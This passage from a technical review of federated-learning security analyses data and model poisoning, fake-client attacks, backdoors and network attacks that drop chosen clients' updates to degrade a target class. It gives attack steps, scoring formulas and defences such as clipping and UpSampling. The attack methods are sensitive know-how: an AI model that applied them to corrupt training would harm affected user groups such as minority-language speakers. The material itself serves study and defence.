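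This leaves two attackers, one who poisons data once without seeing the model and one who breaks into devices and sends false updates whenever the server selects them. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit at 0.1 percent of clients for the data poisoner and 0.01 percent for the model poisoner. They took these limits from surveys and discussions among specialists, including a Google workshop. *BadSampler* (2024), a paper on a later data-poisoning attack, stays within their practical ranges in its experiments.

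The case for low limits on the share of compromised clients rests mainly on the money and effort an attack requires. A cheap phone costs about $25, and a model poisoner also has to break its protections, evade malware scanners and keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Someone with a large network of hacked phones could make money more directly from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's maker might compromise more than a tenth of clients but could probably take over the server as well.

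At $25 each, 0.01 percent of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. However, an attacker needs fewer phones than the number of installations suggests, because many phones never take part. In 2019 Bonawitz and colleagues reported about 10 million active devices a day across several applications. In a system of that size, 0.01 percent is 1,000 phones, which would cost $25,000. A data poisoner could buy 10,000 phones for $250,000 and leave their software unmodified. The number of participating devices also varied fourfold over a day among mostly American users, so the same phones would make up a larger share at quiet hours. The limits therefore look reachable, but 20 percent would still take 2 million phones.

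### Plain averaging with very few attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues used three datasets. They split FEMNIST, which contains letters and digits handwritten by 3,400 people, among 34,000 clients. They split CIFAR-10 among 1,000 clients and Purchase, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, among 5,000. The server picked 25 or 50 clients per round.

The data poisoners flipped labels. The model poisoners trained the model to increase its error, then multiplied the resulting update by a factor such as 10²⁰. The table shows the global model's accuracy under plain averaging.

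| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% poison data | 0.01% poison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The researchers conclude that even plain averaging is "highly robust" in production. That fits the data-poisoning results but not a loss of ten points on FEMNIST or nine on Purchase. They also say that a fall in accuracy from 85 percent to between 78 and 82 percent, which is smaller than either of these losses, would be significant for a real product. It could help a competitor, and the operator might never learn that a better model was possible.

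The size of the loss is also uncertain. The paper's introduction gives the figures in the table, but its results section gives FEMNIST losses of about 2 points for model poisoning and 5 for data poisoning, which reverses their order. On CIFAR-10, 0.01 percent of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, and the paper does not explain how the experiment represented it.

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness to random selection. When each FEMNIST round uses 50 clients and 0.01 percent of all clients are malicious, a malicious client is selected in about one round in 200, or an average of 2.5 times in 500 rounds of training. But they report that a single malicious client, once selected, "prevents any further learning" under plain averaging.

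The two findings are compatible because accuracy here means the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. If an attacker is first selected in round 200 and ruins the model, the run's recorded accuracy is still the best from the first 199 rounds. The model-poisoning column therefore probably shows how far training had got before an attacker was first selected. The chance that no attacker is selected in 500 rounds is only about 8 percent, so in most runs the final model would presumably be useless.

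The measure is more reasonable than it first seems, because a careful operator could keep the best model and discard the ruined ones. But the operator would have to test the models regularly and find a way to keep the attacker out before training could continue. Cao and Gong also object that security depends on the worst case, such as when the server happens to select a malicious client near the end of training.

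Random client selection protects small rounds much better than large ones. *Flamingo* (2023), a paper on secure aggregation, reports that rounds commonly include 50 to 5,000 clients. If 0.01 percent of clients were malicious, about 0.5 percent of 50-client rounds would include an attacker, compared with about 39 percent of 5,000-client rounds. Training with plain averaging would make hardly any progress at the larger size.

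### Clipping and a limit on data

Simple defences made the attacks considerably less effective. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, attacks within the practical limits lowered accuracy by no more than 1 percentage point on any of the three datasets. Even with 1 percent of clients malicious, accuracy fell by less than 1 point in most settings. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1 percent of clients carrying out model poisoning, accuracy fell by less than 5 points under norm clipping and was unaffected under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean.

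These results are consistent with the failures of the same rules when 20 percent of clients were malicious. They suggest that clipping may be enough to defend a large cross-device system against untargeted attacks. Clipping also takes little computation, since the server measures each update once. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round of 5,000 clients. When 10 percent of clients were malicious, the trimmed mean did worse than clipping on FEMNIST despite its stronger mathematical guarantees.

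Limiting the size of each client's dataset helps against data poisoning, because more examples with flipped labels produce a larger and more harmful update. The researchers therefore gave malicious clients far more data than honest ones. On CIFAR-10, a malicious client trained on 50,000 examples, the size of the whole training set, while an honest client had about 50. The researchers reached 50,000 by pooling the malicious clients' data and adding noisy copies.

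Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times the average client's data a practical maximum for poisoning, because a phone can process only so much data during a round. Within that limit, data poisoning had a negligible effect on the robust aggregation rules. It still harmed plain averaging on some datasets, but on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 the effect was negligible even at 1,000 times the average, as long as no more than 1 percent of clients were malicious.

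The genuine training program could enforce such a limit by using only a fixed number of examples. This would work with secure aggregation because the server would not need to see the data or the individual updates, but it would not stop a model poisoner.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning had no effect in cross-silo systems, even under plain averaging. Their experiments had 50 organisations, each of which collected data from many people, and a small share of those people supplied false data. They did not test model poisoning, which they consider impractical because an attacker would have to break into a professionally run organisation and remain there throughout training, or an organisation would have to break its contract. This judgement about the attack's likelihood may be right for most banks and hospitals, but if a hospital were compromised, random selection would not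 protect the federation, since every member takes part in every round.

### Fake clients

The low limits also assume that attackers have to take over genuine devices. Cao and Gong argue that it is much cheaper to create fake ones, since free software can imitate many Android phones on a single computer. In their attack, MPAF, the fake clients need no training data. The attacker chooses a useless model w′, for example one with random parameters, and every fake client sends

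λ(w′ − w)

where w is the current global model and λ is a large number, a million by default in the experiments. The attack resembles model replacement, with a useless model instead of a backdoored one. Since w′ stays the same, the fake updates push in a consistent direction from round to round and do not cancel each other.

Ten fake clients added to 1,000 genuine ones reduced a model trained with plain averaging to random guessing. On Purchase, 100 fake clients lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean by 32 percentage points. Clipping helped only partly. On Fashion-MNIST, the best clipping limit combined with the trimmed mean gave 68 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 85 percent without attack. A stricter limit blocked more of the attack but shrank honest updates too much.

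Shejwalkar and colleagues had excluded fake clients from their study, arguing that a company that can't keep out millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it uses federated learning. The disagreement is therefore largely about which systems have good checks. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) accept that attackers can't add large numbers of fake clients to Gboard or Siri, but they think apps built on third-party code may be vulnerable.

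They also consider attackers who combine a few compromised clients with many fake ones. They assume that a hacked device costs $1 and that one in 100 has the target app and its data, so a compromised client with real data costs $100. The attackers train an image generator on the real data to produce similar examples for the fake clients. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with median aggregation when 20 percent of clients were malicious.

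| Compromised clients | Fake clients | Cost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.6% |
| 1 | 249 | $250 | 13.3% |
| 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.8% |

One compromised client helped the attack almost as much as 200 did, even though it held only one picture of an airplane and none from three of the ten classes. The prices are assumptions, and a real attack on a popular app would cost far more because the app would have many more clients than the roughly 1,000 in the simulation. Still, where identity checks are weak, an attacker could afford to control a large share of the clients. Mouri and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead use malware or a compromised software update to take over a significant share of genuine devices.

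### Backdoors on uneven clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, ran a similar check on backdoors. They first surveyed 14 federated-learning platforms, nine from industry and five from universities. All 14 offer FedAvg and at least one privacy technique, but only three (IBM FL, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower) list a defence against poisoning.

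All three offer Krum, an unattractive choice because it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6 to 46.9 percent without any attack in Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison. The survey covers the features that the software offers but doesn't show which ones companies use, and several of the platforms only simulate federated learning. It may also understate the protection available, because twelve of the platforms support differential privacy, which usually involves clipping updates.

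Chen and colleagues ran their experiments with plain averaging and no defences. Between 1 and 10 percent of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server picked ten clients at random in each round. Under the conditions the researchers call "practical", clients held different mixes of classes, slower devices trained for fewer passes, and some updates failed to reach the server. Under the "ideal" conditions, the devices were equally fast, every update arrived and the data were IID, except on FEMNIST, which kept its original division by writer.

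Random client selection makes many published attacks much harder to carry out. Some of these attacks assume that several malicious clients take part in every round. The researchers calculate that an attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 clients to be 99 percent certain of having at least four among the ten selected in a round. They also put the chance of an attack lasting five consecutive rounds at only 0.001 percent, but this is the chance that one particular client is selected five times in a row. If ten clients are malicious, at least one of them takes part in about 67 percent of rounds, and the chance of this happening in five consecutive rounds is about 13 percent.

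These conditions are still easier for the attacker than those of a deployed system. A malicious share of 1 to 10 percent of clients is 100 to 1,000 times Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit for model poisoning, but a simulation with 100 clients can't test a smaller share than 1 percent, which is one client. That client would take part in about 200 of the 2,000 rounds of image training, while the phones that trained Google's Japanese model took part in about two rounds each.

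Chen and colleagues set a strict condition on scaling. They argue that practical attackers should not scale up their updates, because doing so visibly harms the model's ordinary accuracy. Without scaling, however, model replacement is a much weaker attack. Chen and colleagues do not report the scaling factors or other settings of the individual attacks.

To measure stability, Chen and colleagues average the backdoor's success rate over the last tenth of training and also report how much it varies. If aₜ is the success rate in round t and there are k rounds in that period, the two measures are

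BSA = (1/k) · Σ aₜ

BSV = √((1/k) · Σ (aₜ − BSA)²)

BSA (backdoor specificity accuracy) is the backdoor's average success rate across rounds, and BSV, though called a variance, is the standard deviation of that rate. If the success rate alternates between 90 and 10 percent, BSA is 50 percent and BSV is 40 percentage points, whereas a paper that reported only the final round would give either 90 or 10 percent. The researchers also calculate the average and standard deviation of ordinary accuracy, because an attack that ruins the model is easy to notice.

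They tested up to six attacks on each dataset. EdgeCase is the rare-input attack by Wang and colleagues, and DBA splits a trigger into parts that different malicious clients plant. Several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets under ideal conditions, but the results depended much more on the data under practical conditions.

| Data | Backdoors under practical conditions |
|---|---|
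| Texas100 (hospital records) | EdgeCase stayed effective; DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin were much weaker |
| Purchase100 (shopping records) | DBA did well at one malicious share, but ordinary accuracy collapsed; model replacement mostly failed |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Several attacks still had high success rates, but some were unstable |
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | Success rates could vary widely between rounds |
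| IMDB and AGNews (film reviews and news) | Several attacks stayed effective, and the stronger ones cost little ordinary accuracy |

More malicious clients did not always make a backdoor stronger. Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier research substantially overestimates the risk of poisoning, and their results on tables of hospital and shopping records support this. The results on text are less reassuring, because effective backdoors did little visible harm there and most of the surveyed platforms list no defence against them.

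The paper describes ten untargeted attacks that the researchers built into their software, but omits the results because they were incomplete. It therefore provides no evidence for or against Shejwalkar and colleagues' findings on untargeted poisoning. The practical conditions changed data, devices and connections together, so the comparison also can't show how much of the difference came from lost updates.

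### Lost connections as accidents

Shejwalkar and colleagues expect a small fraction of phones to drop out of each round because of unreliable connections. They say this affects honest and malicious clients equally, so it does not change robustness. In cross-silo systems, they assume that no clients drop out.

If malicious and honest clients lose their connections at the same rate, the malicious share stays the same. Suppose a round has 1,000 clients, of which 10 are malicious, and a tenth of each group loses its connection. The server then receives updates from 9 malicious clients and 891 honest ones, so 1 percent are still malicious. But this calculation leaves out the information in the missing honest clients' data, and it fails if someone chooses which clients lose their connections.

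The paper's threat tables do not include an attacker who controls a router but no client. They divide capability into access to client devices and frequency of attack, where access means the ability to change either a client's data or its updates. Each of the eight threat models combines one of these two kinds of access with a level of knowledge and a timing, so all eight require compromised clients.

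Chen and colleagues model connections in more detail. They assign each client a random value between 0 and 1, usually close to 0, and the higher the value, the more likely the client's updates are to be lost before reaching the server. Some clients therefore lose more updates than others throughout training, which is more realistic than equal losses. However, the value does not depend on the client's data. If Welsh speakers mostly lived in places with poor reception, the model would learn less Welsh even without an attack, and this simulation would not reproduce that effect.

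The attackers in the simulation cannot change anyone's connection, and their own updates can also get lost. Chen and colleagues call communication failures "part of the attack surface", but under their threat model an attacker cannot cause one. They treat poisoning local updates as "the only way" for an adversary to disrupt or manipulate training.

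## Dropping the updates of chosen clients

An attacker can stop a model from learning a chosen class by discarding honest updates on their way to the server, without taking over a device or sending false updates. Severi and colleagues demonstrated an attack that identifies the clients whose updates most help the model learn about the target population, then blocks those clients whenever the server selects them. In one experiment with encrypted traffic, blocking 5 of 60 clients lowered accuracy on the target class from 53 to 6 percent.

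Severi and colleagues suggest that a government could drop updates to make a keyboard model worse at a minority language, or that a company could do so to interfere with the words a model associates with a competitor. Such attacks are easier when the targeted users live in one region, because much of their traffic then passes through the same network.

### Getting between the clients and the server

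The attacker must be able to see and discard traffic somewhere between the clients and the server. Mobile operators, internet providers and governments with power over them can already do this. Anyone else has to break into a network along the route or divert the traffic.

Routers are hard to compromise, but Severi and colleagues cite a 2018 news report that Russia had compromised a core router in attacks on the US energy sector. Relays that pass updates along a chain are typically ordinary computers, which are somewhat easier to break into.

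Route hijacking works from further away. The separately run networks that make up the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. A network that falsely announces the server's addresses receives some of the traffic meant for the server. The hijacker would have to discard only the chosen clients' packets and forward the rest to avoid cutting off other clients too. An attacker close to the clients could jam the radio link instead.

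### Three levels of visibility

How well the attacker can choose clients depends on what the traffic gives away. Severi and colleagues consider three cases:

- **Plaintext.** The attacker can read every update. Severi and colleagues don't expect this in practice and use it to measure the greatest possible damage.
- **Encrypted.** The attacker can see which clients take part in each round, but not what they send.
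- **Encrypted with limited visibility.** The attacker sees only a fixed subset of the clients, such as the customers of one provider.

In a 2023 talk on the work of Severi and colleagues, co-author Cristina Nita-Rotaru called the attacker with limited visibility the most realistic of the three.

In the encrypted cases, the attacker must be able to recognise participants from their traffic. The survey *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (2026) supports this assumption, reporting that the volume and timing of encrypted updates can show which devices are active. *FLARE* (2025) examines encrypted federated-learning traffic over Wi-Fi and warns that hardware addresses could link particular clients to the kind of model they train.

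*Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning* (2022) rules out such an observer by assuming that the channels hide even the presence of communication, so tapping them doesn't reveal who took part. Ordinary encryption doesn't hide whether a client is communicating. Padding messages to a uniform size and randomising their timing would make the traffic less informative, but fully hiding who takes part would also require clients that aren't taking part to send dummy traffic.

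Recognising the same client in a later round is a separate problem. A phone may switch between Wi-Fi and a mobile network, and many phones can share one public address. An attacker at the phone's network provider could track a phone more easily than one at a distant router.

### Finding the clients that matter

The attacker starts by collecting examples of the target population. For Welsh, some ordinary Welsh text would do. Call this set D*, and let ℓ(f, D*) be the error, or loss, of model f on it. After each round, the attacker, who has also joined as an ordinary client to receive the global model, computes

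Lₜ = ℓ(fₜ₋₁, D*) − ℓ(fₜ, D*)

A positive value means the round improved the model on the target population. With encrypted traffic, the attacker can't tell which client was responsible, so every participant gets the same credit, Lₜ. A client's score is its average credit over the rounds it took part in.

For example, suppose there are four clients, only A writes in Welsh, and the server picks two clients per round.

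| Round | Clients | Loss before | Loss after | Credit to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 3.0 | 2.6 | +0.4 |
| 2 | C, D | 2.6 | 2.7 | −0.1 |
| 3 | A, C | 2.7 | 2.4 | +0.3 |
| 4 | B, D | 2.4 | 2.5 | −0.1 |

A's score is 0.35, B's is 0.15, C's is 0.10 and D's is −0.10. B and C have positive scores only because each shared a round with A. As they take part in more rounds without A, their scores should fall.

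If traffic is sent in plaintext, the attacker can apply each client's update to the model separately and measure the resulting loss. A would then stand out after its first round.

After an observation period, the attacker blocks the highest-scoring clients whenever the server selects them. The attacker can keep recalculating the scores and revise the list of blocked clients as evidence accumulates. The list doesn't have to be exact, because blocking the wrong client has little effect on the model.

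### How long the attacker has to watch

The attacker has to wait before dropping updates to avoid blocking the wrong clients, but waiting too long lets the model learn the target class. Severi and colleagues estimate the necessary delay with the coupon collector's problem, the problem of finding how many random draws it takes to see every item in a collection.

Suppose there are n clients, m of them take part in each round, and k hold examples of the target class. For plaintext traffic, the expected number of rounds before c of these k target clients have appeared is about

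(n/m) · (Hₖ − Hₖ₋꜀)

where Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k and H₀ = 0. With 60 clients, 10 per round and 15 target clients, seeing all 15 takes 6 × H₁₅ = 6 × 3.32, or about 20 rounds.

The paper gives about 16 rounds because it replaces H₁₅ with the natural logarithm of 15, which is 2.71. This is about 0.6 lower than H₁₅, and multiplying by 6 makes the result nearly four rounds lower. The harmonic formula itself gives a slightly high result because it allows the same client to fill two places in one round. The true average is just under 19.

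Most of the wait is for the last few clients. On average, the first five appear within 2.3 rounds and the first ten within 6.2, but the last takes another 6 rounds after all the others have appeared. An attacker who needs only five clients can therefore start much sooner.

With encrypted traffic, seeing a client once is not enough. Severi and colleagues base their estimate on rounds that contain no target client, because these clear all ten participants of suspicion. The probability of such a round is

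C(45, 10) / C(60, 10) ≈ 4.2%

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b clients from a. The paper uses the approximation (1 − 15/60)¹⁰, which gives 5.6 percent. The approximation is too high because it ignores that each non-target client picked leaves fewer to pick from.

One such round rules out ten clients and leaves 50 suspects, of whom 15, or 30 percent, are targets. The paper estimates that reaching this level takes 26 rounds, which is a lot for a small improvement over the 25 percent expected from choosing clients at random.

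The scoring method does better because it also uses the other rounds. A round that includes a given target client contains 3.1 target clients on average, counting that client, compared with 2.3 for a round that includes a given non-target client. Target clients should therefore build up higher scores. After 30 rounds, however, each client has taken part in only about five, and chance typically shifts a five-round average by about 0.5 target clients. The difference of 0.8 is therefore large enough to be useful but too small to identify every target.

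### What the experiments found

Severi and colleagues simulated the attack on three datasets. They divided EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, among 100 clients. FashionMNIST, which has pictures of clothing, and DBPedia, which has short encyclopedia texts in 14 categories, were each divided among 60 clients. Ten clients took part in each round. In the main experiments, only 15 clients held examples of the target class, which made up 50 or 60 percent of their data.

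In the encrypted case, after the attacker had watched for 30 rounds, the 15 clients with the highest scores included an average of 10 true targets on DBPedia, 9 on FashionMNIST and 4.75 on EMNIST. Picking 15 clients at random would have found an average of 3.75 targets among 60 clients and 2.25 among 100. Severi and colleagues suggest that the classes in the harder datasets are more distinct, so the model quickly forgets the target class in rounds without a target client and the loss rises visibly.

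The table gives the final accuracy on the target class after 100 rounds for EMNIST and 200 for the other datasets. "Random" means the attacker blocked the same number of clients without trying to identify the right ones.

| Data | Accuracy without attack | Choice of clients | 5 blocked | 10 blocked | 15 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 53% | Random | 54% | 47% | 45% |
| DBPedia | 53% | Scored, encrypted | 6% | 0% | 0% |
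| DBPedia | 53% | Scored, plaintext | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| FashionMNIST | 55% | Random | 53% | 53% | 50% |
| FashionMNIST | 55% | Scored, encrypted | 38% | 13% | 1% |
| FashionMNIST | 55% | Scored, plaintext | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| EMNIST | 80% | Random | 82% | 81% | 82% |
| EMNIST | 80% | Scored, encrypted | 78% | 76% | 71% |
| EMNIST | 80% | Scored, plaintext | 74% | 50% | 2% |

Random blocking did little damage even when it removed a quarter of the clients. Mwanje, Obadofin and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving the Edge*, similarly found no significant change in accuracy on the Flower platform until 90 percent of clients failed at random, though training took longer.

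The attack does poorly on EMNIST largely because the attacker fails to identify many of the target clients. Of the 15 clients it blocks, only five to seven are true targets, so more than half of the targets can still send updates to the model. When Severi and colleagues gave the attacker a perfect list of targets from the start, blocking 10 of them lowered EMNIST accuracy to 40 percent, and blocking all 15 lowered it to zero.

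The collapse on DBPedia is harder to explain. Before the attack, the target class made up 15 percent of all training examples. With five target clients blocked, it still made up about 11 percent of the examples used to compute the updates that reached the server, more than its one-fourteenth share of the test set. But the share of rounds without any update from a target client rose from about 4 to 14 percent. In those rounds, every update came from a client with no examples of the class, and such updates lower the model's output for that class, as in the label-flipping experiments. The ten remaining target clients were probably too few to undo this.

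Results also varied between classes. In a longer run of 300 rounds with encrypted traffic, blocking five clients had these effects:

| Target class | DBPedia | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 54% → 12% | 47% → 39% |
| Class 1 | 87% → 22% | 95% → 94% |
| Class 9 | 60% → 12% | 87% → 82% |

The attack was severe for all three DBPedia classes and minor for two of the three clothing classes. Each figure is the average of only four runs, so differences of a few points mean little. The fall from 87 to 17 percent highlighted in the paper's introduction is the plaintext result for DBPedia's class 1.

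Overall accuracy dropped by an average of only 1 percent with encrypted traffic and 3.88 percent with plaintext.

Limited visibility weakened the attack but didn't prevent it. On FashionMNIST, an attacker who could see 20 of the 60 clients and blocked 10 lowered accuracy on the target class from 55 to roughly 31 percent, a relative drop of about 43.6 percent. The attack grew stronger when the simulation made target clients more likely to be among the visible ones, so a provider that serves the target community would be better placed than a router in an arbitrary location.

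### Why filtering updates doesn't help

Suppose the server selects a set of clients S and the attacker drops the updates of a subset D. The server receives the updates of the rest, R. Let Ū with a subscript stand for the average update of a set. The error that the attack introduces is

Ū_S − Ū_R = (|D| / |S|) · (Ū_D − Ū_R)

where |D| and |S| are the numbers of clients in the two sets. The error is the fraction of updates lost, multiplied by the difference between the lost updates and the others. In the keyboard example, losing A's update of +0.6 gives an error of 1/3 × (0.6 − 0) = 0.2, the whole improvement the round would have made.

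Losing updates at random does little harm because the lost updates resemble the others on average, so the aggregate barely changes. Choosing which clients to drop would also gain an attacker little if the data were IID. When the data is non-IID, however, the attacker can drop the clients whose updates differ most from the rest on the target class. If those clients belong to Welsh speakers, for example, the average then represents a population with fewer Welsh speakers, or none.

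A robust aggregation rule has nothing to remove, because every update that arrives is genuine. The server receives the same updates as if it had invited only the clients in R, so a rule that uses only those updates must give the same result in both cases. Norm clipping has no effect on an update that never arrives, and secure aggregation handles the loss like any other dropout. A rule such as Krum could add to the damage by rejecting the update of the one Welsh client that gets through.

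Tolerating Byzantine clients, which may send anything or nothing, does not guarantee protection against dropped updates. Even if a server tolerates 12 malicious clients out of 60, dropping 5 clients can harm the model if they hold most of the examples of a class. The guarantees for rules such as the median assume that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, so that the remaining clients can replace the missing ones. The guarantees also concern the model's overall error, which barely changes in this attack.

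Besides the updates, the server has a record of which clients it invited and which of them failed to respond. *FLOSS* (Goetze, Felten and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to model missing updates statistically. Let R = 1 if a client's update arrives and R = 0 if it doesn't, and let L be the model's loss on a client's data. Training should minimise E[L], the expected loss over all clients. If the server averages only the updates it receives, it minimises E[L | R = 1], the expected loss over the clients that respond. These two losses generally differ unless updates go missing completely at random. *FLOSS* shows that adding clients doesn't remove the difference, because the new clients' updates go missing in the same pattern.

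One remedy for missing updates was designed for slow devices and people who opt out of training, but the same reasoning applies when an attacker drops the updates. The server estimates each client's probability of responding, π, and selects responsive clients with weight 1/π. If a group responds half as often as others, the server picks its responsive members twice as often. This requires at least some updates from every group. If the attacker blocks every Welsh client, for example, no weight can restore the missing data. The estimate also relies on information such as users' satisfaction with the model, and an attacker's choice of victims may not follow the patterns the method assumes.

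### Missing updates as faults

Most work on missing updates treats them as accidents. *MimiC* (2023) gives an example that closely resembles the attack. Five clients each hold four of ten classes, and when two drop out, the remaining updates contain no information about two of the classes. The paper treats this as a reliability problem and proposes compensating for the lost clients.

In *Keep It Simple*, Huang, Sohail and colleagues (2023) classify dropout as an "infrastructure-level error". They trained a weed detector on images from three farm sites and made one site at a time miss rounds at random. Even when the largest site took part in only a quarter of the rounds, overall accuracy fell by less than 15 percent. They conclude that federated averaging is surprisingly robust. However, the effect varied with the amount of data and the number of classes at the missing site, and an attacker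 could exploit this dependence. Overall accuracy would also hide a severe loss on one species.

Their results suggest that a network attacker could also block a site's downloads of the global model. Accuracy fell more when a site failed to download the new global model than when it failed to upload its own, and an attacker who can drop packets in one direction can usually drop them in the other.

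Surveys of attacks treat malicious dropout as an insider attack. In their table, Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list dropout as an untargeted attack by an insider and jamming as an untargeted attack by an outsider. Neither entry covers Severi and colleagues' attack, in which an outsider blocks chosen clients to harm one class. In their text, Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues come closer to this attack when they warn that losing clients with unusual data could bias a model, for example against minority patients in a medical system. But they describe the attackers as clients that withdraw on purpose, and they note that researchers do not traditionally count dropout as an intentional attack.

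An attacker on the network can remove other people's data from training by dropping their updates, whereas a malicious client that withdraws removes only its own. Someone who wants a model to fail on Welsh, for example, is unlikely to own many of the phones that hold Welsh training data, so withdrawing those phones would probably have little effect.

Raj and colleagues write that attacks on the communication channel and denial of service delay messages, reduce bandwidth or stop clients from connecting, which slows training and lowers accuracy. They treat the harm as a general loss of performance. An operator who follows this description would watch for slow training or many missing clients, but an attack that drops only the updates of chosen clients may cause neither.

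*DROPFL*, a later paper by Qian, Shen and colleagues, considers an attacker who controls the upload channels of some clients and can drop their updates but not change them. In the strongest version, the attacker reads these updates, estimates how much each contributes to the model and drops the most valuable first. With strongly non-IID data, this lowered overall accuracy only from 47.8 to 44.5 percent. The small effect fits the results of Severi and colleagues, whose attack also did little overall damage. Qian and colleagues did not target a particular class, so their experiment can't show whether one class lost much more accuracy than the rest.

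### How far the attack would carry

A serious objection is that the attacker's position is hard to obtain and keep. In the 2023 talk, Nita-Rotaru acknowledged that network partitions are difficult to create and can be detected, that knowledge of the whole network is hard to obtain, and that an attacker has to keep going because training is iterative. A brief route hijack would affect a few rounds, after which honest clients could repair the model. An internet provider or a government could hold this position much more easily, since it need not break into anything, and these are also the attackers most likely to care about a regional language.

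The attack is also harder in a larger federation. In the experiments, each client took part in a tenth or a sixth of all rounds, so the attacker could observe it repeatedly. In a system as large as Google's Japanese language model, a phone takes part so rarely, and among so many others, that the attacker would be unable to distinguish its effect on the loss from noise. The attacker would need some other way to choose phones, such as blocking everyone in a certain region.

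The scoring method also fails in a federation of five hospitals, because all five take part in every round and so receive the same score. The attacker could instead choose a target by blocking one hospital at a time and watching the loss, or may already know which one treats a rare disease. But a hospital whose updates repeatedly failed to arrive would probably investigate. The scoring method works best in federations of dozens or hundreds of clients that the server samples often.

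TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, resends lost packets. In Mwanje and colleagues' tests, this fully compensated for packet loss below 30 percent. Between 30 and 50 percent, training took up to 220 percent longer, but accuracy fell by only 0.3 percent. Above 50 percent, training failed. It also failed when packets took more than five seconds to arrive, because connections timed out before they opened.

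An attacker who discards only occasional packets would achieve almost nothing. To drop an update, the attacker has to block nearly all of the client's packets until the server closes the round, which is possible with control of a router on the route. Delaying the packets past that deadline would have the same effect. If the client can switch to another network, the attacker has to control that route as well.

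Blocking five of 60 clients removes about 8 percent of updates, so the total would look normal, since Google's system lost 6 to 10 percent to ordinary dropouts. A log for each client would look abnormal, because the five victims would fail to deliver an update every time the server selected them, about 28 times each in the 170 rounds after the attack begins. An operator might still blame poor connections, and the attacker could let some updates through, though this would weaken the attack.

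The models in these experiments were small, with two convolutional layers and two linear ones, and accuracy on the target class was often still far from its limit when training ended. Part of the measured damage may therefore be a delay in learning. When nine EMNIST clients held the target class and a perfectly informed attacker blocked three of them, accuracy was 21 percent at round 50 but 50 percent at round 100. On DBPedia, however, with five clients blocked under encryption, accuracy on class 0 fell from 19 percent at round 100 to 6 percent at round 200. These tests don't show how the attack would affect a large model that could already recognize the target class before federated training began.

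The division of the data also favoured the attacker. A minority of clients held all the examples of the target class, which made up at least half of their data. If every client had a few examples, blocking five would change little, and the scores would barely differ. But some real populations are concentrated this way, and the experiments suggest that smaller groups are more exposed. With encrypted traffic, the attacker blocked a number of clients equal to two-thirds of the target group. This lowered accuracy on the digit 1 from 96 to 94 percent when 15 of the 100 clients held examples of it, and from 92 to 76 percent when only nine held them.

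## Dropping combined with poisoning, and a server-side defence

An attacker who can block updates may also control a few clients, and the two abilities reinforce each other. Updates from honest clients that hold examples of the target class correct the malicious clients' false training on it, so blocking those updates leaves less to counteract the poisoning.

### Removing the counterweight

In the second half of their study, Severi and colleagues gave each malicious client the same mix of data as an honest client holding the target class, but relabelled the target-class examples as another class. The malicious client trained on these data and multiplied its update by 10, as in model replacement. With ten clients per round and a server step size of 0.25, each update has a weight of 0.025. Fully replacing the global model would take a factor of 40, so a factor of 10 moves the global model a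 quarter of the way to the poisoned version.

As in the label-flipping example, the model's probability for the right label settles at the share of copies that carry it. If 15 honest and 7 malicious clients each hold the same number of copies and have equal influence, the probability is 15/22, or 0.68. Blocking seven of the honest clients lowers it to 8/15, or 0.53. Blocking two more lowers it to 6/13, or 0.46, and the model then favours the wrong label.

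In the EMNIST experiment, 15 of the 100 clients held the digit 0. The attacker could read the traffic, and the server clipped every update to length 1, which cancels the factor of 10. Accuracy on the digit was 80 percent without an attack, 59 percent with seven clients blocked, 66 percent with seven poisoned and 40 percent with both. The combined attack lowered accuracy by 40 points, five points more than the two separate losses combined. Each figure is an average of four runs, so this difference may be due to chance.

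Without clipping, poisoning alone did more damage than dropping alone, even when the attacker had a perfect list of clients to block. An attacker therefore has little reason to interfere with the network unless the server clips updates, which makes blocking worthwhile.

After only 50 rounds, dropping tended to do more damage than clipped poisoning, because a model cannot begin to learn a class without some examples of it. The difference shrank later in training. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023), by some of the same researchers, found a similar pattern with random connection failures, which generally helped a backdoor attacker while the model's ordinary accuracy was 80 or 90 percent, but no longer did at 95 percent.

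On some wireless systems, an attacker can replace an honest client with a malicious one by sending a single false message. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Federated Learning Revisited*, studied servers that choose clients by the quality of their radio channels, which the clients report themselves. The attacker reports a channel like the victim's but stronger, so the server picks the attacker instead. Lyu and colleagues found that when reports were honest, one stealthy poisoning attack succeeded less than 10 percent of the time because the server seldom chose the malicious client. With forged reports, the attack did about as well as if the server had always chosen that client.

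### Selecting useful clients more often

Severi and colleagues propose a defence called UpSampling. The server runs the same identification procedure as the attacker, scoring clients by how much the loss on the target population falls when they take part. It then selects the highest-scoring clients more often and updates the list as training continues.

Suppose there are n clients, the server has identified s of them, and λ (lambda) is the factor by which it raises their chances. The probabilities for each draw are

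identified client: λ / n

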